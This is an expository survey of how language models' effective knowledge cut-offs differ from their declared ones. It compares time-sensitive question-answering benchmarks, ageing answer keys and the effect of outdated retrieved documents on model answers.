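The training data of these models is public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for copies of the pages. They found two causes for the gap. The first is that developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their programs miss many copies. Two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty stayed in one collection because their footnote numbers differed, and RedPajama's data contained ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler. An old version that appears ten times is likely to influence a model more than a new version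 that appears once.

The other cause is old pages inside new web crawls. Much of the training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. A crawl from 2023 includes many websites that copied a Wikipedia article years earlier and never updated it, so some of its text dates from 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Another model, FalconRW, was trained without pages from Wikipedia's own site, but it still predicted versions from around January 2020 best because it had learned the articles from other sites.

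Removing duplicates more thoroughly can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without these repeats no longer had a sharp low point in March 2020, and its effective cut-off moved earlier because the older copies from the web had more weight.

### Drops in news knowledge

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for models' cut-offs by asking them about dated events, a method that also works on commercial models. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted some 8,400 questions from them. People then chose 1,713 questions whose answers were hard to predict before the news came out, about seven for each week. A typical question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. The researchers rejected questions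 with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the gold answer. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers then put each model's scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find the dates when the average changed. PELT divides the timeline into periods with similar scores, and a penalty for each extra division keeps it from splitting the timeline at every small fluctuation. Because it gives each period a single average, a gradual decline appears as one or more steps.

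| Model | Declared cut-off | Detected drops | Average score before first drop | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
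| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

Grok-4's two drops are only six weeks apart, so they probably belong to a single decline in late 2024, which fits its declared cut-off. When the researchers asked the model for its cut-off, it gave a date about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, was even further off.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to nearly zero in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data may have ended in early 2023, and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of later text.

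GPT-OSS-120B has a single drop, in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues call this nearly a year before the declared cut-off, which they give as July 2024. However, OpenAI's *gpt oss 120b* page gives 1 June 2024, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives June, so the gap is about nine months. According to the model card, the training text focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, so it may include little news from those nine months even if it does run to June 2024.

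The two Gemma models have the same declared cut-off but different detected ones. Cheng and colleagues found that, among models trained on the same data, size did not affect which version a model predicted best. If the two Gemma models also shared their data, the difference probably reflects how much each can recall rather than what each was trained on.

### Other explanations for an early drop

A lower score doesn't always mean that a model knows less. In LLMLagBench, models are instructed to write "I don't know" when they don't know an answer, and a refusal earns no points. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions about events before February 2023 and 46.8% of those about the following 22 months. If every refusal scored zero, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods (1.25 ÷ 0.713 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532). Refusals can therefore account for all of the first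 drop. The model may have refused more often because it knew less, or because its training had made it cautious about recent events.

Refusals explain much less of the drop for GPT-OSS-120B. By the same calculation, its average score on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28, so it was giving many more wrong answers.

Some models refuse questions about events well before their declared cut-offs. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions about events after June 2024, although its declared cut-off was January 2025. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable events around the world, reports that the model Sabiá-3 refused unusually many questions, even about events before its cut-off.

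Another explanation is that less text exists about recent events. People go on writing about an event for years, so a model trained soon afterwards sees only the earliest reports. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) used questions from daily news and found that the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined gradually in the months before their cut-offs. The accuracy of several models then dropped sharply after the cut-off. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that accuracy fell as the cut-off approached. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), performance peaked for information from 2015 or 2017, then declined up to 2020. All three papers suggest a shortage of recent text as a likely cause.

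A shortage of text would explain a gradual decline before the cut-off, but it doesn't fit the drops in February 2023. Of the 35 models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, 11 from nine different companies had their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. These included Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. If a shortage of text were the cause, the newer model's drop should have come later.

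Nine companies are also unlikely to have all ended their main training data at the same time, which weakens the suggestion about Claude Sonnet 4. A shared cause is more likely, such as a change in the web data they all use or in the questions. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok-3 averaged 1.61 up to December 2024 with no earlier drop.

### Financial facts, month by month

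*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on financial facts. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, or 9,000 in all. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the American one. One question asks on which trading day in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close (5 August). Each question is assigned to the month when its answer became public, which may be later than the period it concerns.

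The models answer closed-book and must choose one of four options. The researchers then estimate the cut-off as follows:

1. Calculate the model's accuracy for its release month and each of the 12 months before.
2. Test whether accuracy falls by more than chance would explain.
3. If it does, fit a line with three parts: a high level, a straight decline and a low level.
4. If there is no clear fall or the dates are unstable, add six earlier months and try again.
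5. Repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the dates vary.

During the decline, the fitted accuracy in month t is:

accuracy = low + (high − low) × (end − t) / (end − start)

Here "start" is the last month at the high level and "end" is the first month at the low level. Li and colleagues report the end, when the decline has finished, as the model's boundary.

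| Model | Release | Declared cut-off | End of decline | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
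| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | None found | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | None found | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |

Claude Haiku 5.5's decline began in October 2025 and ended in June 2026, its declared cut-off. Anyone who assumes the model is equally well informed up to that date will overestimate what it knows about the preceding eight months. GPT-5.6 Sol's decline ran from November 2025 to June 2026, and its declared cut-off falls in the middle.

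The test supports the earlier of Anthropic's two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, its reliable knowledge cut-off. The model's accuracy fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The measured date is uncertain, but even the latest date in its range, April 2025, is three months before the training data ends. The last few months of data therefore seem to have added little financial knowledge.

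Google declares a knowledge cut-off of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but says the model's knowledge of some subjects goes only to January 2025. OpenAI says in its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data that it collected some of the data as late as 6 August, more than three months after the declared cut-off.

The effective cut-off also varies by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5's decline ended in March 2026 for market-wide price movements, June for industries and August for economic news and policy. The August date is less certain because it is the latest the test could have found. The order makes sense if policy decisions get more coverage than the details of price movements.

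To check whether later questions were harder, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, which scored close to the guessing rate. Between the first and last four months of the test period, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 points, while the older models' fell by an average of 3.9. Harder questions therefore explain little of Astra's decline, but they could explain a larger share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 10.1-point decline.

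The researchers also measured the effect of refusals. On questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.8% when it had to choose an answer. When it could answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and its score fell to 3.5%. It was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered. Allowing refusals could therefore make this model's cut-off seem much earlier than it is.

A test can also fail to find a drop because a model knows too little, so the absence of a drop doesn't mean that the model's knowledge is current. Li and colleagues found no significant decline for the small Qwen3.5-4B anywhere between January 2023 and March 2026. In LLMLagBench, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had no detectable drop because it averaged only 0.04 out of 2 throughout.

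### Knowledge from after the declared date

A model's knowledge can also extend past its declared cut-off. GPT-6 Astra's financial knowledge did not fall to its low level until June 2026, so it still had some knowledge of facts that became public in May, after its declared cut-off of 30 April. This evidence is fairly strong because the date barely changed across resamples. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol looks larger, at four months, but could be as short as one month.

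Vu and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 2023 while marking answers to FreshQA. They concluded that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both been exposed to text from after September 2021, their declared cut-off. As an example, they print an answer in which ChatGPT correctly dated Russia's invasion of Ukraine to 24 February 2022. They give no example for GPT-4 and rely on their reading of its answers.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain how a model can have information from after its declared cut-off. The cut-off may cover only the main training text, while companies also train the model on users' preferences between answers, which they collect later. A chatbot's hidden instructions can also contain news. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the news that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although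 the model's knowledge ended in November 2024.

A model's answers can also leave out information it has from after its declared cut-off. GPT-4o, with a declared cut-off of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure that the answer came from later training data, because October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date.

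### Sorting questions into "before" and "after"

Many studies use a single cut-off date to decide which facts a model should know. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses Llama-3.1-8B's declared cut-off of December 2023, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's score dropped in March of that year. Messi joined Inter Miami in July 2023, so a question about his new club would fall before a December cut-off but after a March one. If the model answered "Paris Saint-Germain", a tester using December would conclude that it had failed to recall something from its training, while a tester using March would see an ordinary outdated answer.

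A safer approach is to leave out the period of decline. Li and colleagues did this when they tested whether models could recall companies' quarterly earnings per share, comparing earnings published in the months before the decline with those published after it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 87% to 31%. Some of that 31% could be good guesses, because the test accepted answers within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger.

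For testers who can't measure the decline, Paleka and colleagues recommend counting a fact as new only if it dates from at least a few months after the declared cut-off. Using the model's release date instead is safer, provided that the maker doesn't later update the model or its hidden instructions. Neither precaution helps with the "before" group. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that group would have to end in October 2025, eight months before the declared cut-off. That date comes from financial questions and may not hold for football.

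## How do the benchmarks' dates compare with the cut-offs of the models they test?

As of late 2026, most time-sensitive benchmarks contain only facts from before current models' knowledge cut-offs. Several contained facts newer than models' cut-offs when they were released, but the cut-offs have since moved past those facts. A benchmark needs regular updates to keep testing facts from after the cut-offs, and few benchmarks still get them.

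### SituatedQA, MenatQA, TAQA and PAT-Questions

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) starts from about 9,000 questions that people had asked, taken from four existing collections. Annotators marked the ones whose answers change over time, about a third of the total. Crowd workers then wrote a short timeline for some of these, with the current answer, the previous one and the dates when each began and ended. A program adds a date from the timeline to the question, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" About half of the finished items have answers that don't change, because real users ask both kinds of question. A separate part of the benchmark varies the place instead of the date.

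*MenatQA* (2023) makes time-situated questions harder in three ways. The period in the question may not match the one in the text (scope), the text may describe events out of order (order), or the question may add a supposition that contradicts the text (counterfactual). In a test reported in *UnSeenTimeQA*, GPT-4 was given the right article and did worst on the counterfactual questions, answering 54% correctly, compared with 80% of the scope questions and 75% of the order questions.

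TAQA has different answers to the same question for different years between 2000 and 2023. *Set the Clock* (2024) introduced it to train Llama 2 to answer as of a chosen year. The target years were 2022, which the model's training data covered only partly, and 2021, which the data should have covered fully.

PAT-Questions contains only questions about the present. Meem and colleagues published one answer key for December 2021 and another for December 2023, so the answer to "Which team does Messi play for?" would be Paris Saint-Germain in the first and Inter Miami in the second. Some questions need two steps, such as finding someone's current team and then its coach. A program can fetch new answers from Wikidata, but only after a contributor has entered the change.

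### Ten benchmarks side by side

Sizes include training questions.

| Benchmark | Source | Who or what wrote the questions | Size | Dates of the facts | Date of the answer key | Type of question | Still updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Templates | 41,172 | 1367–2018 | 2021 | Time-situated | No |
| TempLAMA | Wikidata | Templates | 50,310 | 2010–2020 | November 2020 | Time-situated, fill in the blank | No |
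| SituatedQA | Older question sets and Wikipedia | Search users; a program adds dates | 12,227 | 1270–2021 | February 2021 | Both | No |
| StreamingQA | News articles | A language model and annotators | 145,719 | 2007–2020 | Each question's own date | Both | No |
| TempReason | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Templates | 48,812, plus 408,000 date sums | 634–2023 | November 2022 | Time-situated, or about order | No |
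| MenatQA | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Adapted from TimeQA | 2,853 | 1367–2018 | 2023 | Time-situated | No |
| TAQA | Wikipedia | Generated automatically | About 20,000 | 2000–2023 | One for each year | Present-anchored | No |
| PAT-Questions | Wikidata | Templates | About 6,000 | The present | December 2021 and December 2023 | Present-anchored | When someone runs the program |
| RealTime QA | News quizzes | Quiz writers | 4,356 by June 2023 | To January 2024 | Week of each quiz | Mostly present-anchored | Stopped January 2024 |
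| FreshQA | The web | Researchers and freelancers | 600 | No fixed range | Date of each version | Mixed | Yes, until at least April 2026 |

Published comparisons sometimes differ from the benchmarks' own papers. *UnSeenTimeQA* lists FreshQA as covering 2022 to the present and drawing on Wikipedia, but FreshQA also covers older facts, such as who founded Amazon, and its writers could cite any web page. Tan and colleagues count ten Wikidata relations in TempLAMA, while the paper that introduced it lists nine.

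A benchmark's earliest and latest dates can also be misleading. TempReason goes back to the year 634, but most of its questions concern the past few decades. It uses a November 2022 copy of Wikidata, yet its range runs to 2023, probably because Wikidata already listed the planned ends of some terms of office.

### Before the cut-off, after it, or both

The declared cut-offs of models released in September and October 2026 fall within a few months of each other. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI gives 30 April for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives June for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The next table compares each benchmark's dates with the cut-offs of these models and of a model from its early tests.

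| Benchmark | Model in early tests | Facts compared with that model's cut-off | Facts compared with the 2026 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | FiD (2020) | Before | Before |
| MenatQA | GPT-3.5 (September 2021) | Before | Before |
| TempReason | ChatGPT (September 2021) | Almost all before | Before |
| TempLAMA | T5 (April 2019) | Both | Before |
| SituatedQA | BART (February 2019) | Both | Before |
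| StreamingQA | The researchers' own (December 2019) | Both | Before |
| TAQA | Llama 2 (September 2022) | Both | Before |
| PAT-Questions | GPT-3.5 (January 2022) | Both, depending on the key | Before, unless someone updates the key |
| RealTime QA | GPT-3 (before June 2022) | Mostly after | Before |
| FreshQA | GPT-4 (September 2021) | Both | Depends on the version |

The facts in TimeQA and MenatQA stop in 2018, so they have always predated the cut-offs of the models tested on them. TempReason's facts mostly do too, since only 6.3% of its level 2 training questions concern 2020 or later.

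TempLAMA deliberately covers years on both sides of the training cut-off. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) took T5, which had been pretrained on web text collected in April 2019, and trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018. The model's F1 was 28.1 on questions about 2010–2018 and 19.8 on questions about 2019–2020. A version trained with the year added before each text scored higher in both periods, but its F1 still fell from 29.6 to 22.2.

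All of TempLAMA's facts are now more than five years older than the newest cut-offs, so it can't test new knowledge, but it is still useful for studying recall. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) uses it to find where in a model's computation the year in a question takes effect. This requires a model that already knows the facts, so the researchers kept only cases where the model showed that it did.

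Zhang and Choi found a similar split in SituatedQA between 267 questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 and 209 whose answers had changed. BART, tested closed-book, got 28.8% of the stable questions right and 5.3% of the changed ones. A system that searched a Wikipedia copy from December 2018 got 7.2% of the changed questions right. Replacing that copy with one from February 2021 raised the score only to 11.5%, because the rest of the system had learned from older questions and answers. Further training on SituatedQA's own questions then raised it to 17.2%.

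FreshQA is the main benchmark that could now cover facts from both before and after a model's cut-off, but only in a recent enough version. The version of 21 April 2026 predates GPT-6 Astra's declared cut-off by nine days and those of the two Claude models by about two months, so it tests all three only on facts they could have learned. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would cover at most a few weeks after the cut-off, and few of the 600 answers are likely to have changed in that time.

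The news benchmarks age in the same way. LiveNewsBench's first test questions date from late 2025, after the cut-off of every model it originally tested but before the declared cut-offs of these four newer models. Testing the newer models on events after their cut-offs would now require a benchmark release from the second half of 2026.

Claude Haiku 5.5's financial knowledge fades well before its declared cut-off, so even the April version of FreshQA could include facts from the period when that knowledge is declining.

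### The same questions for two versions of GPT-4

*UnSeenTimeQA* includes a direct test of how a later cut-off changes scores. The researchers drew 150 questions at random from each of RealTime QA, FreshQA and TAQA and used the answers that were correct in 2023. They put the questions, without any supporting text, to two versions of GPT-4, one with a cut-off of September 2021 and the other December 2023.

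The newer version's accuracy was 177% higher on RealTime QA, 154% higher on FreshQA and 100% higher on TAQA, according to the chart in *UnSeenTimeQA*. These are relative gains, so the newer version got 2 to 2.8 times as many questions right. Every score in the chart is below 50%, so even the newer version missed most of the questions.

The researchers attribute the gains to the later cut-off. OpenAI hasn't published how the two versions differ, and the researchers say in a footnote that they assume the cut-off is the main difference. That assumption may be wrong, because OpenAI could also have changed the model's size, its mix of training text or its training in how to answer when it added newer data. A version that refused less often would also score higher. Refusals can affect scores a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's results on financial questions showed.

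Testing both versions on facts from before September 2021, which both could have learned, would have provided a control. If the newer version also did much better on those facts, part of its gain would be unrelated to the cut-off. The researchers had suitable questions from TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA, but they report results on them for only one version of GPT-4.

It is also unclear whether the newer version learned the facts from news reports or from the benchmarks themselves. RealTime QA and FreshQA were both online well before December 2023, so its training data could have included their questions and answers.

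The later cut-off is still the most likely explanation for most of the gain. The biggest improvement was on RealTime QA, where nearly nine in ten questions need recent information. SituatedQA's results also support this explanation. Zhang and Choi kept the model the same and compared older answers with newer ones, so a difference between models can't explain their result. The changed questions in their study may have been harder, but difficulty can't explain the GPT-4 result, because both versions got the same questions.

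TAQA is an odd choice for this test because its answers go back to 2000 and the TAQA paper deliberately worked with years that Llama 2 had seen. *UnSeenTimeQA* nevertheless groups it with benchmarks designed to avoid contamination by using questions from after the cut-off. TAQA tested the older GPT-4 on newer knowledge only because the 2023 answers were chosen.

### What Wikidata and the news each over-represent

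Wikidata's coverage is best for facts with clear start and end dates, such as contracts and terms of office. Tan and colleagues capped the number of subjects per relation because the database is uneven, but TempReason is still lopsided. Of its 16,017 level 2 training questions, 4,087 are about sports teams and only 245 are about who owns something.

TempLAMA's subjects also tend to be famous. Dhingra and colleagues required both the subject and the answer to have a Wikipedia page, then kept the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each relation. Models' training data probably contains more text about these people and organisations than about most others, so TempLAMA scores may overstate how well models answer questions about less famous subjects.

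Dhingra and colleagues note that the facts in TempLAMA, which come from Wikidata, typically span several years, whereas news is far more likely to describe short-lived facts. Benchmarks built from Wikidata therefore contain many changes of sports club or political office but few of the prices, scores and running totals that people look up every day.

News has the opposite bias. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* (Lauriola, 2026) used the language model Qwen3-235B to classify questions from RealTime QA, FreshQA and SituatedQA by how they depend on time. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group. The first two rows concern how long the current answer had been true when the question was asked.

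| Questions | RealTime QA | FreshQA | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a week old or newer | 68.0 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| Answer more than about a year old | 22.9 | 60.1 | 74.6 |
| Answer does not change | 53.9 | 51.0 | 56.3 |
| Answer changes almost constantly | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Asks for the first, last or nth of something | 6.4 | 25.9 | 34.3 |
| Compares times, such as before or after | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

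RealTime QA's answers are much newer than those of the other two, as expected from weekly quizzes. But more than half of its questions have answers that won't change, about the same share as in the others. Quiz questions are often about a single event, such as who resigned that week, so their answers stay the same. Such questions, like LiveNewsBench's, can't show whether a model has replaced an old fact with a new one.

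None of the three has many questions about constantly changing facts such as share prices, and under 2% of the questions in each compare times. But in TempReason, 45% of the level 2 and 3 questions ask what came immediately before or after something else. A good score on those questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would do on the other three.

Lauriola's figures are approximate. He checked 200 of the labels himself and agreed with about 93% of the labels for how a question refers to time, but only 82.5% of the labels for how its answer changes. He reports sampling 1,000 questions from each benchmark, but FreshQA has only 600, so that sample must include repeats or more than one version. These problems are too small to explain the differences in the age of answers. However, he didn't classify any benchmark built from Wikidata, so the evidence for Wikidata's bias comes from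 how those benchmarks were made.

News benchmarks are also geographically narrow. RealTime QA took its quizzes from two American outlets and one British one, and StreamingQA used question writers in the United States and Britain.

The mix of questions can change how models compare. Lauriola found that a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 56.6% on RealTime QA and a 3-billion-parameter version scored 42.6%, but the two did equally well on questions that needed knowledge from the past year. The gap between them would be smaller on a benchmark with more of those questions, and probably larger on one made up of older facts.

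## What happens when the answer key is older than the model?

India is now the most populous country, but the answer key of SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, still gives China. A model with older knowledge therefore scores higher on this question than one that correctly answers "India".

An outdated answer key mainly affects questions about the present. "Which country has the most people?" needs a new gold answer when the ranking changes, but adding "in 2010" fixes the answer as China. TimeQA's questions specify dates, so their answers should change only if someone corrects the historical record. Facts without an end date are a weak point in such a key, but TimeQA largely avoids them because its dates stop in 2018, three years before its release.

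FreshQA's answer key goes out of date much faster. If its maintainers stopped updating it, the quarter of its answers that change quickly could be wrong a year or so later.

### Three measures of an ageing key

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, studied five general tests of factual knowledge: TriviaQA (2017), BoolQ and Natural Questions (both 2019), TruthfulQA (2022) and SelfAware. They proceeded as follows:

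1. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change. The researchers call these time-sensitive, but they correspond to present-anchored questions.
2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program looked for the current answers on Wikipedia and then on the wider web.
3. Eight fairly small models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions.
4. A language model judged whether the model's answer, the gold answer and the web answer stated the same fact.

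For N questions, the three measures are:

- **Dataset Drift Score**, the share of gold answers that are out of date: (number where gold ≠ web) / N
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate**, the share of questions on which the key penalises an up-to-date answer: (number where model = web and model ≠ gold) / N
- **Temporal Alignment Gap**, the model's agreement with the world minus its agreement with the key: (number where model = web) / N − (number where model = gold) / N

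The gold answer to the population question is China, and the web answer is India. The table shows how much the question adds to each count before division by N.

| Model's answer | Drift | Misleading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Drift depends only on the answer key and the world, so it is the same for every model. The other two measures also depend on what the model knows.

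### How outdated are the keys?

Jiang and colleagues report that the share of time-sensitive gold answers that were out of date ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. Both figures are doubtful because they match, to two decimal places, the paper's figures for how often one model, Qwen2.5-14B, agreed with the web on the same two benchmarks. Someone may have copied them into the wrong table.

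The paper's other results can be used to check the drift figure. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so when the gold answer is out of date, any answer a model gives must match either the web or the key. Of these answers, the misleading rate counts those that match the web, and subtracting the gap from it gives the share that match the key. Drift is the sum of the two, or twice the misleading rate minus the gap. For GPT-4o-mini that is 2 × 17.1 − 4.4, or about 30%, and results for the eight models range from 26% to 30%.

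On Natural Questions, a model can also give an answer that matches neither, so the same sum gives only a minimum, which is about 35% based on GPT-4o-mini's results. The reported figures for the other three benchmarks are 28% to 37%, so a more likely range for all five is roughly 25% to 40%.

Models that know the most new answers lose the most points when the answer key is old. The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the web more often than any other model on all five benchmarks, and it had the highest misleading rate on four of them.

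An outdated answer key can also change how models rank. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the key 70.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 59.1%. Against the web answers, Llama scored 57.6% and Qwen 63.8%. Switching from the key to the web answers moved Llama from second to fourth among the eight models and Qwen from fifth to second. Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since the questions are yes-or-no.

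Jiang and colleagues counted only time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a benchmark's total score is much smaller. Such questions make up 2% of TriviaQA and 20% of TruthfulQA, with the other three benchmarks in between. Multiplying each share by GPT-4o-mini's gap, a corrected key would raise the model's total score by 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 3.1 on TruthfulQA. The effect would be far larger on a benchmark with only present-anchored questions.

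People also checked 105 of the web answers and judged only about 90% accurate. A wrong web answer will usually differ from a correct gold answer, so these errors could account for up to about ten points of the measured drift. They affect the misleading rate less, because the model would have to give the same wrong answer as the search.

### An old passage brings back the old answer

Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage, which may be as old as the answer key. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of +2.67 points, meaning its answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the key. With the passages, its gap was −12.22. GPT-4o-mini's gap went from +4.44 to −14.89. The gap shifted towards the key for seven of the eight models and hardly changed for Llama-2-7B.

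Qwen2.5-7B's results imply that about 26% of the gold answers were out of date. If so, the model gave the current answer to 55% of the questions with outdated gold answers when it didn't see the passage, and to about 27% when it did. Guessing would give a figure close to 55%, so the model may not have known many of the new answers. But 27% is too low to be explained by guessing, which shows that the passages drew the model towards the old answers.

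BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that follows the passage is doing the task as intended. But someone who asked the same question today would get an outdated answer.

### HoH: outdated documents in a search system

Ouyang and colleagues built HoH to measure this problem in systems that retrieve text before answering. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A program compares monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024, and finds sentences that changed.
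2. Simple rules and a small trained model discard changes of wording, such as a corrected spelling.
3. Llama 3.1 70B writes a question with two answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new.
4. The same model checks the result, and later copies of Wikipedia supply further updates.

One question is about the current Master of the Horse. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. By November 2024, HoH had 96,124 questions.

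The main tests used 10,000 of them. A correct answer scores 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. In the table, an "unhelpful" passage is on a similar subject but doesn't contain the answer.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 |
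| Current, plus two unhelpful | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Current and outdated, plus one unhelpful | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| Outdated, plus two unhelpful | −67.1 | −64.9 | −60.7 |

Replacing one unhelpful passage with an outdated one lowered the scores by 22 to 39 points. On a smaller sample of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 88.4 to 63.3. When the models had an outdated passage but no current one, they did much worse than with no text. Llama 3.1 70B gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions with the outdated passage and 29% with no text.

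When both versions were present, the prompt included enough information to avoid these mistakes. It gave the current date, showed when each document was last modified and asked for an up-to-date answer. But the order of the passages still had a large effect. With only the current and outdated passages, Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.8 when the current one came first and 61.5 when it came last. Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83.9 with the current passage first and 61.0 with it last. FreshPrompt puts the newest result last, which would therefore help Qwen2.5 7B and hurt Llama 3.1 70B.

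Better searching solved only part of the problem. HoH's search engine found a current document among its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Favoring newer documents cut the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70%.

HoH's outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble the current ones more closely than most old web pages would. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* also points out that a model could do well on HoH by simply choosing the newest document, though the models tested in HoH often failed to do this.

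Newer models seem less affected by outdated pages. In that later study, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 difficult questions correctly from the supporting pages alone. Adding up to 20 outdated pages per question lowered its accuracy by only 6.3 points, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy on HoH fell by about 14 points. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 15.3 points when some of the added pages were about a slightly different question, such as a record for the United States rather than the world. Many of those pages were newer than the correct ones, so choosing the newest page no longer worked.

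An outdated document is more likely to mislead a model when nothing contradicts it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on official guidance that had changed, mainly in medicine and law. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly without help. Given one outdated document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 30% of those questions, and a Qwen model on 37%, although the prompt didn't ask them to trust the document. When the prompt did, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

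Another experiment kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. For retrieved text, an end date is therefore much more useful than a publication date.

### Keeping an answer key usable

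The easiest remedy is to put a date on the answer key and ask for answers as of that date. This makes a present-anchored question time-situated, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether a model is up to date. To match a 2022 key, a new model has to answer "China" to the population question, regardless of what has happened since.

The date also has to be exact. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* names a year for its FreshQA and SealQA questions and tells models to use the end of that year if they need a precise date. An answer key written in March 2023 could correctly list Messi's club as Paris Saint-Germain, but that answer would be wrong for the end of the year. Changing facts caused 86% of the faulty gold answers that the researchers found while checking models' failures on FreshQA, SealQA and a third benchmark.

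Regularly reviewing the answer key lets a benchmark keep using questions about the present. In HoH, each monthly update changed between 2.4% and 4.0% of the existing answers. This rate is probably higher than usual, because HoH selects facts that have recently changed.

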